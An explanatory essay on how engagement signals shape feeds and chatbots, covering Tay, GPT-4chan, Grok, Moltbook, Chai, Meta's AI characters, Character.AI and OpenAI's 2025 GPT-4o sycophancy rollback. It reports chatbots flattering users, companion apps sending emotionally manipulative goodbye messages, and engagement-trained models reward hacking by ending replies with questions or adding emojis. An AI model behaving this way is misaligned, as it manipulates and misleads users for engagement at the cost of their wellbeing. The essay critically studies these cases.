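- The platform adds one point to an item's popularity for a click, and a further η points (the Greek letter eta) for a like or share. It puts the most popular items at the top.
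- Later readers click more on the items at the top, which adds to their popularity.

If we ignore the effect of the ranking itself, an item's popularity is proportional to 1 + η × h, where h is the average number of likes or shares per click. Suppose an accurate article gets 2 likes or shares for every 100 clicks (h = 0.02) and an extreme one gets 10 (h = 0.1).

| Weight on a like or share (η) | Accurate article | Extreme article | Extreme ÷ accurate |
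|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

When the ranking gives no weight to sharing, the two articles are equally popular. As the weight rises, the minority who share most decide more of what everyone sees. In simulations, raising the weight from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what the two sides read from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also rose, so a platform that wants engagement would choose a high weight. The researchers suggest taxing platforms for each like or share, which would make a high weight less profitable.

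The result depends on who shares. If moderate and extreme people are equally likely to share, a higher weight brings readers closer to the truth, because most people's beliefs are near it. The researchers think this may describe restaurant reviews or film recommendations. They cite Facebook data in which people with strong political views shared more political news but not more sport or entertainment.

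In the model, the truth also lies in the middle of public opinion, so extreme items are inaccurate by definition. If most people are wrong about a question and a committed minority is right, giving more weight to sharing could help. The model is therefore a good reason to worry about political news in general, but it can't show that any particular popular post is false.

### The argument about supply

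The report by Facebook's researchers suggests that the supply of posts isn't fixed either. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a November commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, Clementson (2026) argues that research has paid too little attention to this. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of messages gradually changes for everyone. Short experiments could therefore find little persuasion even if ranking was doing serious harm.

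An experiment could miss how ranking changes what people post. Suppose 10% of posts on a network are hostile before it introduces engagement ranking. After several years, people have learned what the ranking rewards, and 20% of posts are hostile. In the ranked feed, 30% are. Researchers then give some users a chronological feed and find that the hostile share of what they see falls from 30% to 20%. The experiment measures how the ranking selects among existing posts, but it misses the earlier rise from 10% to 20% because both groups' feeds draw on the same posts, which had already become more hostile.

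This applies to Meta's 2020 election experiment and to a more recent one. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports that researchers cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months. They found no measurable effect on beliefs, trust in the media or polarisation. This is good evidence that removing most of these posts from one person's feed for a few months has little effect on their opinions. It doesn't show what would happen if those sources lost most of their audience and had less reason to publish.

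The Bluesky experiment is harder to reconcile with Clementson. It found no significant change in what participants posted, though some might be expected if ranking teaches people what to write. But the result was imprecise, and the experiment changed only the posts that participants saw. Their own posts still went to people whose feeds were mostly unchanged, so an angry post would have earned about as many likes as before. The experiment therefore tested whether people copy the posts they see, and was only a weak test of whether they learn from the reactions to their own.

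Facebook's 2018 change did alter the audience's feeds, so it is a better test of the wider effect. Germano and colleagues used Italian surveys from June 2017 to June 2018 to compare people who relied on the internet for political information with people who didn't. After the change, the share of internet users who placed themselves outside the moderate centre rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to the other group. Before it, the share among all respondents was about 36%. The difference became clear only from the third month, which is consistent with people needing time to adapt. Hostility between supporters of different parties rose by about 0.12 standard deviations according to the paper's table, although its text gives the figure as 0.9. American surveys of Facebook users had results in the same direction.

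Italy also held a general election in March 2018. The results held when the researchers excluded January to March, but the campaign could have had a lasting effect on people who followed politics online. The Italian survey's questions were about the internet in general, not Facebook. Surveys of readers also can't show whether the posts had changed or the ranking had just selected different ones.

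Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Facebook changed its ranking during that period, but the count alone can't show whether the change contributed to the rise, because the conflict itself would have made people angrier.

Clementson's argument is plausible, and the learning experiments support one part of it, but nobody has yet shown how much of the supply is due to ranking. A platform could find out by changing its ranking for whole regions at different times and tracking what the same accounts post before and after. Changing a whole region at once would alter the reactions received by people who post mainly for a local audience. Facebook's earlier tests with extra likes and comments show that it can also vary feedback, but it would need to record the tone of people's later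 posts as well as how many they write.

### When a post takes seconds to make

This learning takes time, partly because people have to make each post. Image and video generators remove much of that effort. In the simple formula for the gap between posts, cutting the effort to a hundredth cuts the best gap to a tenth. This may be why so many AI-made pictures designed to attract reactions already appear on Facebook.

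Trial and error also goes faster when posts take little time to make. If one picture in 200 becomes a hit, someone who makes one a day waits 200 days for a hit on average, while someone who generates 50 a day waits four. They can then produce variations on the successful picture and drop the rest, without knowing why it worked or caring about the subject. A feed that recommends posts from strangers lets them do this without building a following first, and payment for reach gives them a reason to continue after the likes lose their appeal.

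Attention doesn't grow with the number of pictures, so if thousands of people use the same method, each picture will earn fewer reactions, and the formula then predicts slower posting. The people most likely to give up first are those who still take their own photographs, because each post takes them more effort. Developers can speed up the trial and error further by training a language model to win over a simulated audience before any real person sees the post.

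## Tay, GPT-4chan, Grok and Moltbook: chatbots that copy the people around them

Parties and publishers on Facebook learned what to post from the reactions they got. A chatbot can pick up a crowd's way of talking without any such reward, simply by copying. There are two main ways for this to happen, because the probability a language model gives to each possible next word depends on two things:

P(next word | context, parameters)

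Training sets a model's parameters, which normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context is the text the model is currently working from, including the company's instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and anything the model has looked up. Training a model on a forum's posts changes its parameters, so it tends to write like that forum in every conversation. Putting a few of the posts in the context, with an instruction to match them, can produce similar writing without changing the parameters, but removing the posts or the instruction ends the imitation.

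### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the company designed it to imitate a good-natured young American woman. On its website, Microsoft promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports.

Within hours, Tay was posting racist and politically inflammatory messages. Some users had told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning because the words are already in the context. But eWeek reports that Tay went on to generate similar messages itself, which suggests that users' messages were also affecting its later replies, through either further training or a store of phrases. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but didn't explain the mechanism,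 so Tay is the least well understood of the four cases.

Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended the account, according to *Tay (chatbot)*, and by 25 March the company had confirmed that the bot was offline. Some users set out to corrupt the bot, as Microsoft said, but any bot that learns from its users will learn most from those who talk to it most. Blocking those users afterwards doesn't remove what the bot has already learned, so the company also has to restore an earlier version.

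### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, trained a chatbot to imitate users of the forum 4chan. Kilcher started with GPT-J, a freely available language model, and fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a narrower set of text. *This breaches every principle of human research ethics* (Mellor, 2022) describes that text as 134.5 million posts, covering three and a half years, from a 4chan board notorious for conspiracy theories, racism and sexism.

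The training only taught the model to imitate. 4chan has no like button, and the training didn't reward posts for drawing replies. Kilcher still found that the model reproduced the board's offensiveness, trolling and distrust. If 30% of the replies on a forum are insults, a model that imitates it perfectly will write insults about 30% of the time. If insults also draw more replies and developers reward the model for replies, the share can rise well above 30%. A developer could correct the rewarded model by changing the reward, but the imitating model has no reward to change, so it needs different training data.

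Kilcher then let bots running the model post on the board. They wrote about 15,000 posts in a day, more than 10% of the board's posts, according to The Next Web. After he upgraded them and they posted for another day, their total passed 30,000 and he retired them. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reports that users took several days to realise they were dealing with a bot.

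Researchers condemned Kilcher for experimenting on people who hadn't agreed to it. In a report archived by the AI Incident Database, Kilcher replied that the board was already so toxic that bots writing in the same style changed nothing. That may be true of the board's tone, but Kilcher offered no measurements, and the bots wrote a tenth of the posts, a large share for a forum.

Kilcher also released the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In a comment on the model's page, *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, the company's chief executive called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". The site turned off the tool for trying the model online and later blocked downloads. According to The Gradient, Kilcher had stressed that the model slightly outperformed others on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness. The test doesn't measure whether a model is abusive. Many of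 its questions concern popular misconceptions, so a tendency to contradict common beliefs may have raised the model's score.

### Grok

Users of X can bring Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, into a conversation by tagging its account. Grok is separate from X's feed ranker, though the two share code. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

xAI traced the problem to Grok's instructions. Its explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces, identifies three of them:

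- Grok should be blunt and not worry about offending people who are "politically correct".
- It should understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its answer.
- It should reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

xAI found these lines through ablations, removing parts of the system to see whether the behaviour stopped. It concluded that the instruction to match the tone had led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. It also concluded that the attempt to be engaging had overridden what it calls Grok's core values.

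Grok had instructions to write engaging replies, but nothing in xAI's account involves counting likes or training Grok on them. The model had only a description of the goal, and it wrote what an engaging person in that thread might write, including hostile replies when the thread was hostile. This differs from approval-seeking learned in training, because no approval signal had shaped the behaviour.

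The faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and lasted 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI disabled the bot, removed the old code that had brought the instructions back, and said it would publish the new system prompt. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly without a full update. This kind of fault is therefore easy to introduce and to fix, whereas GPT-4chan would have needed retraining.

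xAI's explanation was convenient, because it cleared the underlying model in the same week that the company launched Grok 4. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, suspected at the time that the posts came from an early release of Grok 4. In Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, she said that a fix would probably require retraining and that new prompts and filters were only "Band-Aids".

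The ablations support xAI's explanation, but they show only that those lines were necessary for the behaviour. Another model might have responded to the same lines with nothing worse than sarcasm, so Grok's training may also have contributed. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) thinks it probably did. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

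Prompts also have a limited effect on a chatbot's answers. According to The Decoder, the New York Times put the same questions to Grok under different prompts. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but its answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left.

When users later asked Grok 4 for its surname, it didn't have one, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about what the bot had called itself during the incident. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of this and points to the fix, a new line telling Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of earlier versions. Grok's output had become part of its own context within days, creating a feedback loop without any training.

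### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum like Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks with little supervision. Many of Moltbook's agents run on a free program called OpenClaw, which activates them at regular intervals. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps writing something.

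Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity, and screenshots spread around the world. The forum was still running in June, when the longest study ended.

An agent on Moltbook can pick things up from the site only through its context, which includes the posts it reads, its saved notes and files written by its owner. Posting there doesn't retrain the agent's model. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that the owner's files determine an agent's beliefs, writing style and subjects. So every agent has some human direction, even if nobody has touched it for weeks.

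### How much of Moltbook people directed

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure more direct involvement from the timing of posts. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompting it on impulse should make the gaps uneven. The measure is

unevenness = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral themes, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. The phrase "my human", which had sounded like a sign of attachment, came from Moltbook's instructions.

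*Autoreflection* (2026) objects that uneven posting doesn't prove a person was involved. An agent may wake early because another agent mentioned it, go silent because its owner's laptop is off, or check the forum without posting. Moltbook also shortened the timer from every few hours to every 30 minutes during Li's fourteen-day study.

Suppose an agent posts every four hours for eight days, then every half hour for the next six. It makes 48 long gaps and 288 short ones. The gaps average one hour, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 hours. The agent's score of 1.2 would class it as human-influenced, even though nobody had intervened.

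Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had uneven rhythms. Li says this is because people operating agents by hand returned first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and says automated agents returned first because they needed no manual work. These explanations contradict each other, so the 54.8% is a rough estimate at best.

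The number of people involved is also uncertain. Li cites security researchers who found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million registered agents. In *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles, nearly all with one agent each. The 17,000 figure covers all registered agents, including any that never posted. The 106,916 figure may count some people several times, because 71% of the accounts had a default picture and no biography.

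### Whether agents learn from votes and replies

Most agents had little chance to learn from replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of the agents that posted never returned to their own threads and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Until about 1 March, the checklist didn't include a step for checking replies.

The instructions had much clearer effects. Moltbook's reference file had long advised agents to upvote good posts, with little effect. Around 1 March, a new checklist told them to upvote whatever they enjoyed and not to post merely because time had passed. The share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while daily posts fell by 48%. The researchers had only four days of data after the change.

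In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents adapt to votes. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and checked whether its next ten moved towards the three with the highest scores and away from the three with the lowest. On average they didn't, and the results were much the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's later posts more like that post either.

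In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The most popular agents wrote about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one, and 71% of 9,214 agents moved further from their self-descriptions after that post. But agents were drifting from their self-descriptions during their first week anyway. Also, 57% of all posts in the data were automated commands for creating a crypto token, and more than half of those appeared on 9 February alone. An agent that joined in posting these commands would seem to post more, and less in character, after almost any earlier event. The test with shuffled scores is more convincing because it measures whether agents move towards what earned votes.

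Communities can still become more uniform without any agent learning. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 communities for 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 communities and less alike in eight, but the agents that stayed longest did not converge. Newcomers' first posts already resembled those of the community they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed slightly longer, for 3.7 weeks instead of 3.4. Posts typical of a community also earned more votes. Some agents may have left early because their owners switched them off for doing badly.

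Moltbook's agents therefore seem mostly to be copying the outward form of a forum. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) considers this likely, but leaves open that agents may have a kind of social behaviour unlike ours. Even the resemblance to human forums is limited. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) compared the meaning of agents' posts with that of Reddit posts. In a typical week, an agent's posts varied much less than a Reddit user's (0.49 against 0.79, where 0 means identical posts), and they became more repetitive over the agent's first month. Agents' posts also differed from Reddit users' posts slightly more than Reddit users' posts differed from one another.

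Some agents stayed varied, and their owners seem to have helped. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Among survey respondents with more varied agents, 69% said they judged their agent partly by its originality, compared with 39% of the others. One owner had an agent writing about the cost of food, noticed that it kept responding to the same things, and broadened its subject to finance. Another didn't much care what the agent wrote as long as it earned karma, Moltbook's running score of votes. Such an owner could let approval shape the agent's posts again by rewriting its instructions whenever its karma stopped rising.

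## Chai: a chatbot selected for keeping people talking

A company can automate what that Moltbook owner might do by hand. Chai Research runs a companion app, in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The company records which replies keep users talking, trains a model to predict which ones will, and uses the predictions to choose what its chatbots send. Few companies with companion apps have published anything like *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), which describes the method and its results.

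In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, recalls making news and recipe bots that nobody wanted. Then his sister made a therapist bot, and by the next day the app had 20 active users, who spent an average of 20 minutes on it. He also noticed that people loved getting compliments from a bot.

### Labels from users' behaviour

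Irvine and colleagues used GPT-J, the same language model that Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned on 4chan posts. In the imitation stage, they fine-tuned it on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. For the reward stage, they needed to know which replies were engaging. Paying people to judge would have been slow and expensive, so they took labels from users' behaviour.

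The first label depends on whether the user carries on. If a conversation has N replies from the chatbot, the label for reply number i is

label = 1 if i ≤ N − K, otherwise 0

where K is the number of replies at the end that count as bad. When K is 1, any reply that the user answers is good. When K is 2, a conversation with ten replies has eight good ones and two bad ones, even if the user stopped because their bus had arrived. Users on the free version also had to stop after 70 messages a day, however much they were enjoying themselves.

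The second label comes from a button users press to get another version of a reply. A reply gets 0 if the user pressed the button and 1 if not. According to Chai Research's blog, its chatbots were sending over 70 million replies a day. Users rated only 1% of them but retried about 20%, which gave the company some 14 million retry signals daily at no extra cost.

The company collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and noted what the user did next. The reward model was a version of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, and its largest reported training run used 24 million of these examples. It learned to estimate

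R(reply) = P(label = 1 | the reply and the conversation before it)

The researchers chose to show the model the last 256 tokens of the conversation, roughly 200 words. That was enough to predict whether someone would answer the next message, but the model could not take into account whether they had been talking all night.

### Choosing among four replies

For each message from a user, the chatbot writes several drafts. The reward model scores them, and the app sends the draft with the highest score:

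reply sent = the draft r, out of r₁ to r₄, with the largest R(r)

Suppose a user writes that they had a fight with their sister and are going to bed. The drafts and probabilities below are invented. The last column is the product of the other two, which assumes they are independent.

| Draft | User continues | No retry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sleep well. You could call her tomorrow." | 55% | **94%** | 52% |
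| "That sounds hard. What did she say?" | 84% | 90% | **76%** |
| "Wait, don't go! I have a secret to tell you." | **92%** | 76% | 70% |
| "Fights happen in families." | 60% | 72% | 43% |

A reward model trained on whether people continue the conversation would pick the secret. One trained on retries would pick the advice to sleep, and one trained on both would pick the question about the sister. If the user had received the first draft and gone to sleep, it would have counted as a bad reply under the continuation label but a good one under the retry label.

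### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai tested its reward models on live users, comparing each with the same chatbot sending its first draft. The paper's abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer, but the largest gain from a reward model in the results is 51%. That figure comes from a test, designed to last about twelve hours, of the continuation label. The 70% is hard to check because some sentences in the paper still have an "X" where a number should be.

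Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. The gain reached about 50% with 24 million examples, although 14 points of that came from giving the model more of each conversation to read. Making the reward model ten times larger added only five points. Writing 16 drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14%. The researchers stayed with four because writing 16 cost more and took longer, and a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

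The most informative test lasted 30 days and gave each version of the chatbot to a separate group of at least 10,000 new users. The table shows changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Retries | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
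| Continue and not retry | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The retry label barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much as the continuation label did. The 12.6-point gap in retention is about twice the combined uncertainty the paper reports, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The result fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which sessions can be longer because people are enjoying themselves or because they find it hard to stop. Pressing "retry" is a clearer sign of what a person wants than staying in a conversation, and using it as the label also seems to have been better for the business.

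Chai counted someone as retained if they sent at least one message on day 30. It published only relative changes, so a 30% gain could mean that 13 users in 100 came back instead of 10, or 39 instead of 30.

### Honesty, wellbeing and dependence

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk for longer and come back more often when they find a chatbot captivating. They did not test whether the chatbot's replies were honest, whether users felt better or worse after a month, or whether anyone had come to depend on it. Users gave the maximum four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. That suggests most people liked what they read, but someone can like every message and still regret staying up late to chat.

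The main measure also leaves out the heaviest use. On 25 October 2022, half of the 531,044 conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% of them, or about 6,400, had more than 500. A few very long conversations can distort an average, so the researchers counted only conversations with up to 100 messages. This was sensible, but it means the headline results on length don't cover the people for whom dependence would be the most obvious concern.

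Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues later studied how companion apps, including Chai, respond when users say goodbye. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), they found that many of the apps replied with emotionally manipulative messages, much like the promise of a secret in the example. Users then stayed longer, in some cases engaging up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye. A continuation label would reward such messages, but the finding doesn't prove that it produced them. A chatbot could also have learned them from novels in its training data, which contain many scenes of one character begging another to stay.

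### Selecting replies and retraining the model

Choosing among drafts leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. Like a feed ranker, the reward model can only pick from what is already there. If 1% of drafts beg the user to stay, the chance that at least one of four drafts does so is

1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

So even a reward model that always preferred begging could make it only about four times as common. If the company turned the reward model off, the chatbot would go straight back to its old behaviour.

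Retraining does not have this limit. Each round of reinforcement learning starts from the chatbot produced by the previous round, so a reply that was once rare can become the usual one. Once retrained, the chatbot also needs less computation for each message, because the app no longer has to generate several drafts.

Irvine and colleagues described their method as a first step towards this. They planned to use the latest conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn, which would create a feedback loop like the ones in recommendation feeds.

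### Chai since 2023

Chai's next paper kept the selection step but changed how the candidate replies were generated. In *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the app picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. In a 30-day test, users spent more time with this mixture than with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, and came back more. The paper describes reward-model selection only for the small models, so selection may explain part of the difference.

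By the time of the Latent Space interview in early 2025, Chai had 1.4 million daily users and was generating 16 drafts for each reply. Beauchamp said that a simple reward model predicts whether the user will respond, and admitted that some gains are superficial, because training any model to swear makes people find it about 20% funnier. VoiceRank's summary of a podcast that Chai sponsored mentions a model trained for engagement that began ending every message with a question. This is reward hacking, since a question invites an answer even when it serves no other purpose, though a summary of a sponsored podcast is weak evidence that it happened.

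Chai has since moved on to retraining. CHAI's *AI Post Training* reports that the company used ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as before, with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and that results kept improving. Its *Applied Research* page names monetisation and engagement as the metrics that better AI improves. In July, CHAI (2026) announced annual recurring revenue of $100 million, while Apple was reviewing its app for the App Store.

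### The same cycle at Meta

The fullest account of such a cycle comes from Meta, which lets people create and talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters. Seven of the eight versions that came after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them.

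Meta's engineers trained models to predict whether a user would carry on the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, two signals much like Chai's. They decided not to use either as a direct reward. People often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when saying thanks or good night, so the signal favoured flattery, as OpenAI also found with ChatGPT. Han and colleagues had seen the same thing with hearts and goodbyes. People also tended not to reward clarifying questions, so the thumbs-up model scored long answers higher. The engineers used the two models only to help choose training examples, and relied mainly on trained annotators' judgements of which of two replies was more engaging.

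Even so, real users talked 2.9% less to version 12, which had started using far more emojis. The reward model trained on user traffic had scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. The engineers concluded that they had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably, and afterwards they kept the share of higher-scoring replies below 65%.

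In one experiment, the engineers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could no longer raise the score. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, as Grok did with hostile threads on X. The engineers had to clean up those messages as well.

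Meta's safeguards protect its measure of engagement from a faulty reward model. The company also checked for safety violations and tested how well characters followed their instructions, but its published tests don't cover loneliness or dependence.

### Character.AI

Character.AI was a companion app much better known than Chai. According to Contrary Research, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021 and returned to Google in August 2024. The app's users create characters, often based on popular fiction, for other people to talk to. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, Lee and Joseph put its audience at over 20 million people a month and mention widespread concern about its young users. Shazeer told the investment firm a16z that making things up was "not a problem" for an AI friend, and compared the product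 to a comic book.

Much less is known about how Character.AI learned from its users. According to Blockchain News's summary of the company's account, its safety training included reinforcement learning based on user feedback. That feedback could be ratings, reports of harmful replies or something else. The summary is not evidence that Character.AI scored replies by whether people kept talking, as Chai did.

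In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. Other families also sued. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) describes the lawsuits as claiming that chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm. The deaths are established, but that claim remains an allegation, and a settlement doesn't decide whether it is true. Even proof of harm wouldn't show that a reward for engagement was to blame, because a chatbot can also follow a dark story by staying in character.

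Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that computing costs rise with every conversation. Feeds have this problem to a lesser degree, because showing a video to one more person costs little, while a chatbot has to write each reply. A user who talks all day without paying therefore loses the company money.

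At the auction, a company called Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid at over $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash. Disney is paying $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims.

The dispute is now about users' chat histories. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the draft sale contract included none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* (2026) reports that by late November, 42 attorneys general wanted the court to stop the sale of chat histories. Character.AI says it will not transfer the accounts or data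 of under-18s. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a chatbot that posed as a therapist during a test by consumer groups and promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". The court has not yet approved the sale.

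## ChatGPT: an update that flattered users, and what flattery does to people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began withdrawing it because the model flattered people. Part of the cause was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to replies. Chai wanted people to keep talking, so it had labelled replies by whether they did. OpenAI was trying to build a better general assistant, and users' approval was one of several rewards it used.

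OpenAI explained in a post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and tests in more detail.

### A new reward in the mixture

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately and then combined them. After imitation training, OpenAI rewards the model using a combination of signals that measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like it.

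The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI doesn't say what that signal measured.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Someone asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw, and two rewards score each possible reply, one for quality and one for predicted approval. If w is the weight on approval,

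total = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

| Reply | Quality | Approval | Total if w = 0.2 | Total if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.74** | 0.65 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | **0.75** |

The praising reply scores higher than the critical one once w exceeds one third. Near that point, a small change in the weights makes training favour the other reply, and the same can happen for thousands of similar prompts. Several modest changes could therefore add up to a large shift in behaviour.

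OpenAI's account fits this pattern, but the company called it an early assessment. It has not published the weights or shown what happens when it removes one change at a time. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, but it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

### The version called HH

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it with fixed sets of questions, safety checks, hands-on trials by staff and a small A/B test. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) draw on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the update, and that the one that did best in the A/B test became known as HH. Four employees said users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

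The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it was too eager to prolong conversations and its praise was excessive. OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some only felt the behaviour was slightly off, but three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

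The company released HH because users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. The test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used ChatGPT. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them, even if its advice has got worse. The fixed test questions and safety checks didn't depend on users' approval, but none tested for sycophancy, so the only warning came from the staff's impressions of the model.

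Users complained as soon as the release was complete. One asked mockingly whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The people who complained publicly may not have been typical, so their reaction doesn't show that most users disliked HH. Some users may have liked being called a genius at first but tired of it by the weekend.

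The earlier version, from late March, was known as GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates, including GG, as too sycophantic, but the company went back to it to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG came before the reward added in April, so that reward can't explain all of ChatGPT's flattery.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would announce even subtle updates, because it had expected few users to notice this one.

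### Return visits

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the New York Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues asked why it mattered. By April 2025 the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure of success.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure, arguing that people return when ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is often true, since someone who gets good help with a tax form has a reason to return with the next one. HH also included changes meant to improve science and coding, so some of its extra visits may have come from better answers. But counting return visits has the same weakness as measuring session length in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, because it doesn't show whether a person came back for help or for praise.

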